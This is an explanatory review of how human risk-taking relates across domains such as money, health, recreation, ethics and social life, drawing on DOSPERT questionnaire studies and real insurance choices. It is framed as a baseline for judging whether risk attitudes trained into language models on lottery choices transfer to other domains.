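# Human risk-taking across domains as a baseline for judging how risk attitudes transfer in language models

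## The question and the concepts it needs

People differ in how much risk they take, and most take more in some parts of life than in others. Economists have studied this mainly with gambles over money, and psychologists with questionnaires about everyday behaviour. Researchers now give the same gambles and questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some also retrain the models to take more or less risk.

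Suppose a developer trains a model only on choices between money gambles, pushing it towards the riskier option each time. The developer then asks it whether a patient with a bad knee should have surgery, how likely it would be to take a skydiving class, and whether to contradict a boss in a meeting. Its answers might become more risk-seeking on all three questions, stay the same, or shift a little on skydiving and hardly at all on surgery. Wang, Li and Chen (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They trained models on choices between lotteries and then gave them DOSPERT, a questionnaire that scores risk-taking separately in five domains, or areas of life.

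Judging such a result requires a standard of comparison, and people are the obvious one. *Beyond money*, a study of human investors' attitudes, opens with the question of whether an adviser should steer a retirement saver towards riskier assets because she enjoys skydiving, or whether the hobby is irrelevant to her finances. Even if the hobby is relevant, we should be careful about concluding that a model is a little like a person because its training on lotteries also changes its attitude to skydiving. Explaining why requires some definitions.

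*Risk-taking* is what an agent (a person or a model) does, or says it would do, when an option is risky. It depends partly on *perceived risk* (how risky the agent judges the option to be) and partly on the benefit the agent expects. *Risk attitude* is how far the agent accepts or avoids uncertainty about outcomes, given the risks and benefits it perceives. A model that starts recommending knee surgery after training may have become more tolerant of risk. It may instead have come to judge surgery as safer, in which case its risk attitude may not have changed.

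The two disciplines also define risk preference somewhat differently. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) explains that psychologists usually mean a propensity to do things that are rewarding but could end in loss, while economists more often mean a tendency to choose higher variance in returns, whether or not anyone can lose. One of the sample questions in Wang and colleagues' lottery data includes an even chance of $100 or $200, which is risky only in the economists' sense because nobody can lose. Skydiving is risky in the psychologists' sense, so an experiment that trains on lotteries and tests on skydiving changes the meaning of risk as well as the domain.

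### One gamble, measured

A coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an *expected value* of $50, which is the average payout with each outcome weighted by its probability (0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0). If someone finds a sure $40 exactly as good as the flip, then $40 is her *certainty equivalent* for the gamble. Her *risk premium* is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, or $10. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion*, following the economist John Pratt's 1964 work, describes the premium as the most income an agent would give up to avoid the risk. Someone with a certainty equivalent of $50 for the same flip is risk-neutral, and someone with a certainty equivalent of $60 is risk-seeking, with a premium of −$10.

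Not all papers on language models follow this convention. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) subtracts the expected value from the certainty equivalent, then divides the result by the prize for one set of lotteries and by the expected value for another. The woman with the $40 certainty equivalent would score −0.1 on the first scale and −0.2 on the second, whereas the textbook formula gives +$10. Negative scores on these scales indicate risk aversion, so a reader who misses the change of sign will mistake a cautious model for a risk-seeking one.

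*Expected utility* theory is the standard explanation of why someone would accept $40 for a gamble worth $50 on average. The agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and the expected utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarizes the theory as the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Philosophers mostly treat this rule as advice on how to choose, while classical economists often used it to describe how people do choose.

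Suppose the woman's utility is 0 for nothing, 5 for $40, 6 for $50 and 10 for $100. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as a sure $40. The curve through these points is *concave*, meaning that it flattens as it rises: the first $40 adds five units, and the next $60 adds only five more. She prefers a sure $50, with a utility of 6, to the flip, even though the flip also averages $50, because losing that $50 would lower her utility by more than gaining another $50 would raise it. If the curve were a straight line, she would value the two equally, and if it were convex, meaning that it steepens as it rises, she would prefer the flip.

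Two formulas for the curve recur in this literature:

- Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA): u(x) = −e^(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion.
- Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA): u(x) = x^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or ln x when θ = 1, where θ above zero means aversion and θ below zero means risk-seeking.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) works through this coin flip for a CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar. The average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 = 0.684, so the certainty equivalent is −100 × ln 0.684, or about $38. An α near 0.0082 gives the woman's $40. A CRRA curve with θ near 0.24 also gives $40 if x is only the prize, so this gamble alone can't distinguish the two agents.

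The CRRA and CARA agents diverge when the prize is ten times larger. The CRRA agent values an even chance of $1,000 at $400, because its certainty equivalent grows in proportion to the stakes, while the CARA agent values it at about $84. A CARA agent also values a gamble the same whether it is rich or poor, whereas a CRRA agent's valuation depends on its wealth. A CRRA agent with θ = 1 would value the original $100 flip at about $49 if it already had $1,000 in the bank, but with nothing in the bank it would accept any sure sum, however small, instead of the flip. So even a perfect match to the training gambles doesn't show how a model will choose when the sums are larger, let alone when the decision is about surgery.

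Both formulas describe a degree of risk aversion, which is different from a fixed habit of choosing the safe option. Dhoot and colleagues want their agent to take a sure $40 over the coin flip, but to take the flip over a sure $5. A model that had only learned to pick the certain option would get the $40 question right and the $5 question wrong. In both formulas, x stands for dollars. A curve over dollars does not determine the curve over years of healthy life, so the mathematics so far does not predict how training on lotteries should affect advice about a knee.

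### What fine-tuning does

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The models that Wang and colleagues trained have seven or eight billion parameters. From a stretch of text, the formula computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Developers first set the parameters through pre-training, a long phase in which the model learns to predict an enormous quantity of text. *Fine-tuning* comes afterwards. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a training step that starts from a pre-trained model and adds information specific to a task or domain. Fine-tuning is *narrow* when the added examples are all of one limited kind, such as choices between lotteries.

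Wang and colleagues first chose a utility curve that they wanted the model to follow. They generated random pairs of lotteries and used the curve to choose between them, with some noise. If U(R) and U(S) are the expected utilities of the riskier and the safer lottery, the probability of choosing the riskier one is 1/(1 + e^(−β(U(R) − U(S)))), where β sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. The lottery with the higher expected utility is nearly always chosen when the difference is large, but either may be chosen when the difference is small. The most risk-seeking curve they used was CRRA with θ = −5. An agent with that curve would value the $100 coin flip at about $89.

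During training, the model reads a pair of lotteries and assigns a probability to the answer chosen using the curve. If that probability is 0.3, the training program computes a penalty of −ln 0.3 = 1.20 and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11. Supervised fine-tuning repeats this process over many pairs. Wang and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one and measures the gain against a frozen copy of the original model.

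The model is trained on lotteries and correct answers, without the curve itself, and several quite different changes to its parameters would produce those answers. It could come to value dollars differently, learn a habit specific to two-option questions with percentages, or become bolder in general. In all three cases it would score well on new lotteries, but its answers about the knee, the skydiving class and the boss would differ. The model also has no separate set of parameters for money. Wang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save computing resources, but those parameters are active whatever the topic of the question.

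*Transfer* is a change in a model's risk-taking in a domain it was not trained on, caused by training in another domain. Measuring it requires comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, because a model that gives bold answers about skydiving afterwards shows no transfer if it gave the same bold answers before.

### Two meanings of "domain-specific"

Researchers often call human risk-taking domain-specific, which can mean either of two things. One is a *mean-level difference*, where an agent, or the average agent, takes more risk in one domain than in another. The other is low *rank-order consistency*, meaning that the people who take more risk than others in one domain are not the ones who do so elsewhere. Here are four invented people, scored from 1 (very cautious) to 7 (very bold), with two possible sets of health scores.

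| Person | Money | Health, if the order holds | Health, if the order breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Carla | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Dan | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Where the order holds, everybody is two points more cautious with health than with money, a large mean-level difference. Yet Ana is the boldest in both domains and Dan the most cautious, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is a perfect 1. Where the order breaks, the average person takes just as much risk with health as with money, but the correlation is zero. Knowing that Ana is bold with money tells an insurer nothing about her health. (Individuals do shift in that version, Carla up two points and Ben down two. The shifts cancel out.)

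People can keep their rank order on a trait even when the average level of that trait changes. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, illustrates this with talkativeness. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in the queue at the Department of Motor Vehicles, but the most talkative person at the party is probably also the most talkative in the queue. Mata and colleagues make the same point about change over time, noting that self-reported risk-taking falls with age while people largely keep their places relative to one another.

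Writers easily shift from one meaning to the other. *HEXACO Personality Traits and Risky Choices in Hypothetical Financial Lotteries* argues that risk-taking is domain-specific because one person may accept financial risks and avoid health risks, which is a difference in level. A few lines later, it cites evidence that extreme sports enthusiasts take more recreational risks than other people but are not especially prone to financial ones, which concerns order. Both observations can be true, but they support different conclusions.

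### Which human finding fits which model quantity

Rank order requires a population, so a single fine-tuned model has none, even though it can be more cautious about health than about money. To study rank order in language models, researchers have to assemble a population first. Fish and colleagues computed correlations across 29 models. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares the ordering of six models on three tasks. In *Stick to your role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) studied personal values by having each model play 50 or 60 personas and checking whether the personas kept their order after conversations on different topics. When they assigned no persona, they had to measure *ipsative* stability instead, which is whether one individual's own priorities keep their order. In their example, Jack has ipsative stability if he always values tradition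 more than benevolence, whereas rank order concerns whether he always values tradition more than Jane does.

Other quantities describe a single model. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) scores each model on its level, which is its average position relative to risk neutrality across all the tasks, and on its domain sensitivity, which includes any switch from risk-averse to risk-seeking between domains.

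| Human finding | What it takes to observe it | Counterpart in models |
|---|---|---|
| People take more risk in one domain than in another | One agent, several domains | One model's scores compared across domains |
| Those who are bold in one domain tend to be bold in others | Many agents, several domains | A correlation across many models or personas |
| When one of a person's risk attitudes changes, others change too | One agent, before and after | Transfer in one fine-tuned model |

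Even with the right row, human scores do not automatically apply to language models. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, objects that a language model does not come from the population on which psychologists calibrated the test, so its score may not mean what a person's score means. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that a model is less like one person than like a family with different members, in which case it would need its own reference group. These are fair objections to saying that a model has a human trait. They matter less when comparing the same model's scores on the same test before and after training, though the training could change how the model interprets the questions.

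Using the second row to predict the third is an easy mistake. Suppose that across people the correlation between risk-taking with money and with health is 0.3. Then someone one standard deviation bolder than average with money is, on average, 0.3 standard deviations bolder than average with health. But making a person bolder with money might not make her bolder with health by that amount, or at all, because the correlation may come from age, sex, upbringing or anything else that differs between people and affects both domains. A model and its fine-tuned copy differ only in their training. Training several copies on different curves, as Wang and colleagues did, produces a kind of rank order, but the experimenters created it by varying a single thing. If the copies fall in the same order on health as on money, the experiment has shown transfer several times, but this is little evidence of whether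 models differ from one another as people do.

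## What questionnaires show about human risk-taking across domains

Much of the evidence on how people's risk-taking in one domain relates to their risk-taking in another comes from the DOSPERT questionnaire. Weber, Blais and Betz introduced it in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale* (2002) because they were unhappy with older scales that gave each person a single score. One of these, which Kogan and Wallach published in 1964, consists of twelve dilemmas from different parts of life. In one, the respondent picks the lowest chance of success at which an accountant with a severe heart condition should agree to a dangerous operation. The respondent's score is the sum of all twelve answers. Weber, Blais and Betz argued against combining answers like this because people who take risks in one domain often avoid them in another.

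Weber and colleagues began with 101 risky activities. They asked 560 undergraduates at Ohio State University, with a median age of 18, to rate how likely they were to do each one, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). They kept the ten activities in each domain whose ratings agreed best with those of the domain's other activities, then revised the list and gave it to another 357 students. The published version has 40 items, with eight each for health and safety, recreation, ethics, and social life, and four each for investing and gambling.

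Researchers now mostly use a shorter version. In *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, Blais and Weber (2006) cut the scale to 30 items, six per domain, and reworded some items that suited only American students. For example, disagreeing with your father became disagreeing with an authority figure. They also widened the rating scale to seven points, so a domain score runs from 6 to 42. The averages below come from their 359 English- and French-speaking adults, and the standard deviation (SD) shows how much people differed.

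| Domain | Two of the six items | Average score (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Having an affair with a married person; keeping a wallet that contains $200 | 16.9 (6.6) |
| Financial | Betting a day's income on horses; putting 10% of annual income into a new business | 19.6 (7.7) |
| Health and safety | Driving without a seat belt; drinking heavily at a social function | 20.6 (7.4) |
| Recreational | Taking a skydiving class; camping in the wilderness | 22.4 (9.1) |
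| Social | Disagreeing with an authority figure; moving far from one's extended family | 32.6 (5.7) |

Respondents can rate the same activities twice more, once for how risky they seem and once for how much benefit they would bring. Weber and colleagues used these ratings to separate people's attitude to risk from their perception of it. The scale's official page, *DoSpeRT*, no longer recommends this procedure. The current *Scoring Instructions for the DOSPERT Scale* require only the likelihood ratings, which yield a sum for each domain and a domain-general score. The general score comes from a statistical model fitted to the answers of 3,123 US adults in *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference* (Frey, Duncan and Weber, 2020).

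The new procedure is quicker, but without ratings of perceived risk an experimenter cannot tell whether training changed a language model's risk attitude or only its perception of the risks. According to the instructions, general scores from different populations are not directly comparable because they do not map onto the original rating scale. Plain domain sums map onto that scale, so they are safer for comparing a model with people.

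All of these are statements about what people would do. In the 2002 study, 121 of the students reported a month later how often they had recently done risky things. Their stated likelihoods correlated with their reported behaviour in the same domain at 0.74 for ethics, 0.71 for health and safety and 0.64 for recreation, but only 0.37 for money and 0.21 for social risks. The financial ratings correlated slightly more strongly with past health risks (0.43) than with past financial ones. This is probably partly because teenagers have few chances to take financial risks and the measure of past financial behaviour had just three items.

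### How closely the domains are related

Weber and colleagues ran a *factor analysis*, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that explain which answers rise and fall together. They found six factors, because the financial items split into gambling and investing. The factors were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.23 in the first group of students. Weber and colleagues concluded that no single index could capture a person's risk-taking.

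The same students' plain domain scores correlated more strongly, at 0.44 on average. This kind of factor analysis lets an item belong partly to several factors, which can absorb some of the overlap between domains. The plain correlations are the relevant ones for comparing domain scores.

The best full set of figures for the 30-item version comes from *DOSPERT+M* (Rosman, Garcia and colleagues, 2013), which used a panel designed to represent the US population. About 214 of the respondents rated how likely they were to do each activity. The right-hand column gives the figures for Weber and colleagues' first group, based on the ten items per domain that the researchers kept from the original list.

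| Pair of domains | US adults (about 214) | Ohio State students (about 540) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical and health/safety | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Health/safety and recreational | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Financial and ethical | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Financial and recreational | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Recreational and social | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Financial and health/safety | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Ethical and recreational | 0.30 | 0.46 |
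| Financial and social | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Health/safety and social | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Ethical and social | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Every correlation is positive, so people who take more financial risk than others also tend to take more of every other kind, though the tendency is modest. The correlations between the five domains are similar in Frey and colleagues' much larger sample, averaging 0.32 and ranging from 0.01 to 0.69.

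These correlations are imprecise. With 214 people, a correlation of 0.30 between financial and health scores has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.42. The scores also contain noise, which pulls correlations towards zero. Psychologists measure one kind of noise with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 1 when people answer a scale's items consistently and near 0 when their answers to different items are unrelated. Alpha was 0.66 for Rosman and colleagues' financial items and 0.71 for their health items. To estimate what the correlation would be if both were measured perfectly, the standard correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two alphas, which raises it from 0.30 to 0.44.

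Questionnaire scores are also noisy over time. When Weber and colleagues' students repeated the questionnaire after a month, their recreational scores correlated at 0.80 with their earlier ones, but their financial scores correlated at only 0.44. Students' first financial scores therefore predicted their later financial scores about as well as they predicted their recreational scores from the first day. The students had filled in a longer form the first time, which may have lowered the retest correlations. Researchers should still be wary of calling a money–health correlation of 0.30 low when the money score correlates so weakly with its own retest.

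How a domain is defined also matters. Rosman and colleagues added six medical items, including knee replacement surgery, giving blood and joining a drug trial. Willingness to do these things was almost unrelated to DOSPERT's health and safety score (0.12), which covers seat belts, alcohol and sunscreen. It was more closely related to financial (0.33) and social (0.41) risk-taking. The medical items were poorly correlated with each other (alpha = 0.49), so these figures are not very secure. Still, a model's advice about a bad knee and its DOSPERT health score are evidence about different things, so one is not a substitute for the other.

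Financial risk-taking also divides into separate domains, investing and gambling. In *Testing Risk-Taking Behavior in Chinese Undergraduate Students*, the two correlated at 0.21, less than either did with recreation (0.33 and 0.36). In Weber and colleagues' second group, investing and gambling correlated at 0.33. Lottery questions resemble gambling more than investing, so if training a model on lotteries changes its answers about investing, even that may be a form of transfer.

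### Two results that look like inconsistency

Blais and Weber report that 87% of the variation in risk-taking scores came from differences within individuals across the five domains, and only 13% from differences between individuals. A general tendency to take risks therefore seems to explain very little of the variation.

But the 87% includes average differences between domains that everybody shares. The average respondent scored 16.9 on ethics and 32.6 on social risks, and a gap like this counts as within-person variation even if everyone has it and people rank in the same order in both domains. Blais and Weber's published averages imply that shared differences make up about half of the within-person variation. Without them, a person's overall boldness accounts for about a third of the remaining variation instead of 13%, which agrees with the correlations in the table.

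Weber and colleagues (2002) labelled each student risk-averse in a domain if the student scored more than one standard deviation below average, risk-seeking if more than one above, and neutral otherwise. Of 116 students, none was risk-averse in all five domains and only four were risk-seeking in all five. The researchers took this as evidence that individuals are inconsistent across domains.

The same table shows that only two students were risk-seeking in one domain and risk-averse in another, compared with about 33 expected if the domains were unrelated. Most students were neutral in some domains and leaned one way in the others. Weber and colleagues chose these students to cover a wide range of total scores, which may have brought in some unusually consistent people, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

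### The case for a general factor

If all the domains correlate positively, one explanation is that each person has a general level of risk-taking that affects every answer. Researchers have mostly tested this with a *bifactor model*, which splits each answer into three parts:

answer = (a × general score) + (b × domain score) + remainder

Each person has one general score, which applies to all her answers, and a separate score for each domain, which applies only to her answers in that domain. The remainder is what is specific to the item, plus noise. The numbers a and b, called *loadings*, vary from item to item, and the computer chooses the values that best reproduce the correlations between answers. The model keeps the general and domain scores uncorrelated, so a person's recreational score describes how much bolder she is about recreation than her general score would predict.

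Suppose the skydiving item has a general loading of 0.4 and a recreational loading of 0.6. Squaring the loadings shows that the general score explains 16% of the variation in people's answers to the item and the recreational score explains 36%, which leaves a remainder of 48%. If an item about seat belts has a general loading of 0.5, the model predicts a correlation of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 between the two items, because they belong to different domains and only the general score connects them.

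Highhouse, Nye and colleagues (2016), in *Structure of the Dospert*, fitted a bifactor model to 921 people's answers and found a general disposition to take risks as well as domain-specific ones. According to a summary by Morgan, Reidy and Probst (2019) in *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions*, domain scores mostly did best at predicting outcomes close to their own domain, such as health, while the general score did better at predicting counterproductive behaviour, which spans several domains.

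DOSPERT might produce a general factor only because all its items have the same format. In 2017 Frey, Pedroni, Mata, Rieskamp and Hertwig gave 1,507 adults a far more varied set of 39 measures. These were of three types: self-reports of willingness to take risks, self-reports of how often people did risky things, and tasks with real payoffs. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, the raw correlations were weak, averaging between 0.08 and 0.20 among measures of the same type and between 0.03 and 0.13 across types.

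Yet *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports a general factor that accounted for 61% of the variation the model explained, with seven specific factors accounting for the rest. General scores were also stable. Among 109 people who repeated the measures six months later, they correlated at 0.85 with the earlier scores.

Weak correlations can support a stable score because the noise in different measures tends to cancel out when we add them together. Suppose 39 measures all correlate at 0.10 with one another because of one shared factor. That factor explains just 10% of the differences on any single measure, so each is a very poor guide to it, but the total of all 39 would have a reliability of about 0.81. A general factor can therefore be easy to measure with enough questions and still explain little about any one answer.

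The 2017 factor came mainly from people's self-reports, and it extended to real activities such as smoking. Choices between money lotteries had their own specific factor. Experiments that train language models on lotteries therefore start from a type of choice that is not an especially good indicator of general risk-taking in people.

### Does the general factor add anything to correlated domains?

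Researchers can describe the correlations between domains with or without a general factor. Frey and colleagues compared both descriptions, and several variants, using the 3,123 US adults. They split the sample in two, developed some of the models on one half with the question labels hidden, and checked them on the other.

A single general factor accounted for only 19% of the variation in answers, compared with 38% for five correlated domains and 44% for the best bifactor model, which had one general and six specific factors. Frey and colleagues chose the bifactor model partly because it fitted better than the five domains and partly because its domain scores are easier to interpret. A version with six correlated domains and no general factor fitted about equally well, although it left out four of the 30 items. So the data clearly rule out a purely general trait, but they don't show that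 a general factor plus specific ones describes the answers better than several overlapping domains.

*Beyond money* appears to provide stronger evidence, because adding a general factor greatly improved the model's fit to 304 adults' answers on the 40-item DOSPERT. The fit rose from 0.56 to 0.87 on an index where 1 is perfect, and from 0.67 to 0.92 after some adjustments to how items related to domains. The model with the general factor was a *second-order* model, in which the general factor influences the domains and the domains influence the answers, unlike a bifactor model, where the general factor influences answers directly.

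The comparison is less informative than the size of the improvement suggests. The model with the general factor had six more adjustable numbers than the model without it, one for each domain. Letting the six domains correlate freely would have required fifteen, one for each pair, so the model without the general factor must have treated the domains as unrelated. Given the table of correlations, that model could be expected to fit poorly. The test shows that the domains are related and that one shared factor describes those relations fairly well.

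*Beyond money* also tested whether the general factor predicts real choices. Participants made 120 choices between a sure amount and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $16, and one choice counted for real. The study defined the risk premium as the percentage of extra expected value that a gamble needed to match the sure amount, so a positive premium indicates risk aversion. People with higher general scores needed a smaller premium (a standardized effect of −0.17). The investing score had an effect of −0.12, which was not quite statistically significant. Both effects are weak and differ only slightly, although the study concludes that the general attitude matters more than the financial one.

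An older study by Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2011) reached the opposite conclusion. It used single questions from Germany's household panel, a large survey, about people's willingness to take risks in general and in areas such as driving, finance and health. According to *Beyond money*, the answers were associated with both a lottery decision and whether a household owned stocks, but the domain questions predicted behaviour in their own domains better than the general question did. The methods differ considerably. A question about financial risk is very close to the decision to buy stocks, whereas a general score built from 40 answers has much less noise than any single question. The panel's approach and DOSPERT seem to measure something in common, since their scores correlated at 0.48 in the first study of *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

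Some of the general factor may also reflect a habit of answering, since a person who circles high numbers whatever the question will look bold in every domain. Rosman and colleagues excluded 14 of their 344 respondents for giving the same answer to every item in at least one set of ratings, but milder versions of this habit are harder to detect. *Is the DOSPERT gender invariant?* found that the bifactor structure differs between men and women, which makes it risky to compare their general scores.

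### Four profiles

Frey and colleagues then looked for groups of people with similar combinations of general and domain scores. They found four robust groups, which together covered 66% of the 3,123 adults.

| Profile | Share of sample | Typical pattern | Women | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 21% | Risk-averse except in social and ethical matters, where they are average | 71% | 39 |
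| Recreational adventurers | 18% | Risk-averse in general, bolder about recreation | 59% | 36 |
| Financial gamblers | 15% | Bolder about investing and gambling, more careful about health | 40% | 34 |
| Daredevils | 13% | Bolder in most domains, average on investing, more cautious socially | 26% | 30 |

A general factor would roughly predict the cautious and the daredevils. The adventurers and the financial gamblers are each bold mostly in one area, and there are almost as many of them. A third of the sample fitted none of the four profiles well. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that the number of groups depends partly on the analyst's choices, though they found very similar profiles in each half of the sample.

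The financial gamblers are the most interesting group for someone judging a model. They make up about one in seven American adults, and a model trained on lotteries would resemble them if it became bolder about gambling and investing and slightly more careful about health. If it became bolder about nearly everything, it would resemble the daredevils, who are about equally common.

### What the ethical and social items measure

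A low score on the ethical items may reflect honesty or loyalty as much as caution. These items include keeping a stranger's wallet, having an affair with a married person, passing off someone's work as one's own and revealing a friend's secret. Most people would probably say that keeping the wallet is wrong, and would return it even if nobody could ever find out. Weber and colleagues found that students who were keener to make a good impression reported much less ethical risk-taking (a correlation of −0.51) and somewhat less health risk-taking (−0.34).

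The ethical and health domains also overlap. In the first 2002 study, drunk driving and buying illegal drugs were on the ethical list, but students' answers to these items grouped with their answers about binge drinking and smoking. The drugs item was later moved to the health list. A willingness to break rules may therefore contribute to the correlation of 0.63 between the two domains, the highest in the table.

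The social items have a different problem. Several are about speaking up, such as disagreeing with an authority figure or defending an unpopular view at work, and others are about choosing a career one enjoys or admitting to unusual tastes. Blais and Weber's respondents rated these activities as much less risky than those in any other domain, so a high score may just mean that a person is outspoken and sees little to lose. Women usually report less risk-taking than men, but in the *DoSpeRT* norms they report more in the social domain. When Weber and colleagues revised the items for their second group of students, the social score's correlations with the other domains fell to between −0.15 and 0.13.

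Shou and Olney developed a new scale in *Measuring Risk Tolerance across Domains*, partly because DOSPERT's items can be ambiguous and do not always describe the kind of risk their domain is meant to cover. Researchers who use DOSPERT should at least look at the individual items. For example, one item is about keeping a found wallet. If a model becomes more willing to do this after training on lotteries, it may have become less honest, which would be a worse result than a greater appetite for risk.

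### What both sides can accept

The dispute between general and domain-specific accounts has softened. Weber, who argued in 2002 that no single index could capture risk-taking, also co-wrote the 2020 paper, which finds both general and domain-specific components. Evidence for a general trait includes positive correlations between domains in nearly every sample and a general score that stays stable for months. Supporters of domain-specific accounts can reply that this score leaves much of the variation in answers unexplained. In Frey and colleagues' preferred model, the general factor explains about 17% of that variation and the domain factors about 27%, while the remaining 56% is explained by neither.

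Knowing how much risk a person takes in one domain helps slightly in guessing how much they take in another. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between financial and health risk-taking is 0.30, someone who takes more financial risk than average has about a 60% chance of also taking more health risk than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. For ethics and health, with a correlation of 0.63, the chance is about 72%.

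## What people do across domains when the stakes are real

Saying on a questionnaire that you would bet a day's income on a horse puts no money at risk. A family that picks a health plan with a $3,000 deductible, however, may have to pay $3,000 in medical bills before the insurer contributes. Economists have therefore looked for people who face several decisions with real money at stake at once, to see whether those who take more risk than others in one decision also do so in the rest.

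### Six choices at one company

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) used data of this kind from Alcoa, an aluminium producer, in *How General Are Risk Preferences*. They studied 12,752 of its US employees, who were 44 years old on average and earned about $58,000 a year. For 2004, each employee chose how much health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance to have. Each also decided what share of their contributions to a 401(k), an American retirement account, to put in nearly risk-free funds.

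Within each type of insurance, the options differed almost entirely in how much money the employee stood to lose, so the researchers could rank them from riskiest to safest. About half the employees chose the health plan with no deductible, and 17% chose the one with the largest. Alcoa had just replaced its health, drug and dental plans, so nobody could keep last year's plan out of habit. The table gives rank correlations, which would be 1 if employees fell in the same order on both choices and 0 if their positions were unrelated.

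| | Health | Drugs | Dental | Short-term disability | Long-term disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.40 | | | | |
| Dental | 0.24 | 0.28 | | | |
| Short-term disability | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | | |
| Long-term disability | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.59 | |
| Retirement saving | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The ten correlations between types of insurance average 0.27, below the 0.36 for DOSPERT's five domains. The five correlations between insurance and retirement saving average only 0.04. In a sample this large, even those are distinguishable from zero, but knowing that someone buys the safest insurance barely helps predict whether she invests cautiously. Yet all six decisions are about money and would probably fall within DOSPERT's financial domain.

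Einav and colleagues examined why retirement saving was so different. The correlations barely changed when they compared employees with similar amounts of home equity, a check on whether employees might have had other savings that the company's records didn't show. Employees who were probably more financially sophisticated were slightly more consistent. For example, the correlation between health insurance and retirement saving was 0.07 for salaried staff and 0.01 for hourly workers. Perhaps less sophisticated employees make more mistakes when they choose investments, which would hide a risk attitude that applies to both decisions, but the correlation was tiny even among salaried staff.

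The insurance correlations could also be too high because people who expect to be ill should buy more of several kinds of insurance, whatever their risk attitude. The researchers tried to remove this effect by controlling for each employee's predicted and actual claims. With these controls, the average correlation across all six decisions fell from 0.26 to 0.23 in a version of the analysis designed for choices with only a few options. Claims are an imperfect guide to what employees expected, but illness doesn't seem to explain most of the pattern.

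Short menus have the opposite effect and can make consistent people look inconsistent. Suppose 100 employees each apply a single risk attitude to every domain. In one domain, the risky option is such a bad deal that only the boldest employee takes it. In another, it is such a good deal that only the most cautious employee refuses it. Everyone has behaved consistently, but the correlation between the two choices is about 0.01.

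A correlation of 1 is therefore an unrealistic standard, and Einav and colleagues suggest instead comparing how well a person's choices in other domains predict a given choice with how well other variables predict it. Employees' other five choices explained 23% of the variation in their choice of health plan, whereas age, sex, pay and other personal characteristics explained 4%. For retirement saving, the other choices explained 0.4% and personal characteristics 4%.

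### Whether one risk attitude fits every choice

Correlations can show whether people who are more risk-averse than others in one domain are also more risk-averse in another, but not whether a person is equally risk-averse in both. To find that out, economists have to calculate, for each domain, the level of risk aversion that would explain the person's choices.

Suppose a household can reduce its car insurance deductible from $500 to $250 for an extra $25 a year, and has a 5% chance of making a claim. The lower deductible saves it only $12.50 a year on average, so a risk-neutral household would turn the offer down. A household with constant absolute risk aversion would accept if its coefficient of risk aversion, α, were above about 0.002 per dollar. If the household received the same offer on its home insurance, with a 2.5% chance of a claim, it would accept only if α were above about 0.0038.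 If it turns down the car offer but accepts the home offer, no single α is consistent with both choices.

Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts*, used a model to test whether real households' choices of deductible for home and car insurance reflected stable risk preferences. They rejected that hypothesis. Many households seemed to be more risk-averse when insuring their homes than when insuring their cars.

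This is a difference in level, and households could still rank in the same order of risk aversion across domains. The result also depends on the assumption that households know how likely they are to make a claim. A family that overestimates the chance of a burglary will pay for a low home deductible because of that perceived risk, even if it is no more risk-averse about its home than about its car.

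Another difficulty, raised by Dillenberger and Lu (2026) in *Pure Risk*, is that neither the Alcoa study nor the deductible study separates people's attitude to risk from the value they put on the outcomes. A homeowner might find a $500 bill harder to bear just after a storm has taken the roof off than after someone has dented the car. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, assumed that preferences are stable rather than testing it, and used households' deductible choices to narrow down what those preferences could be. Their model allows for departures from expected utility theory.

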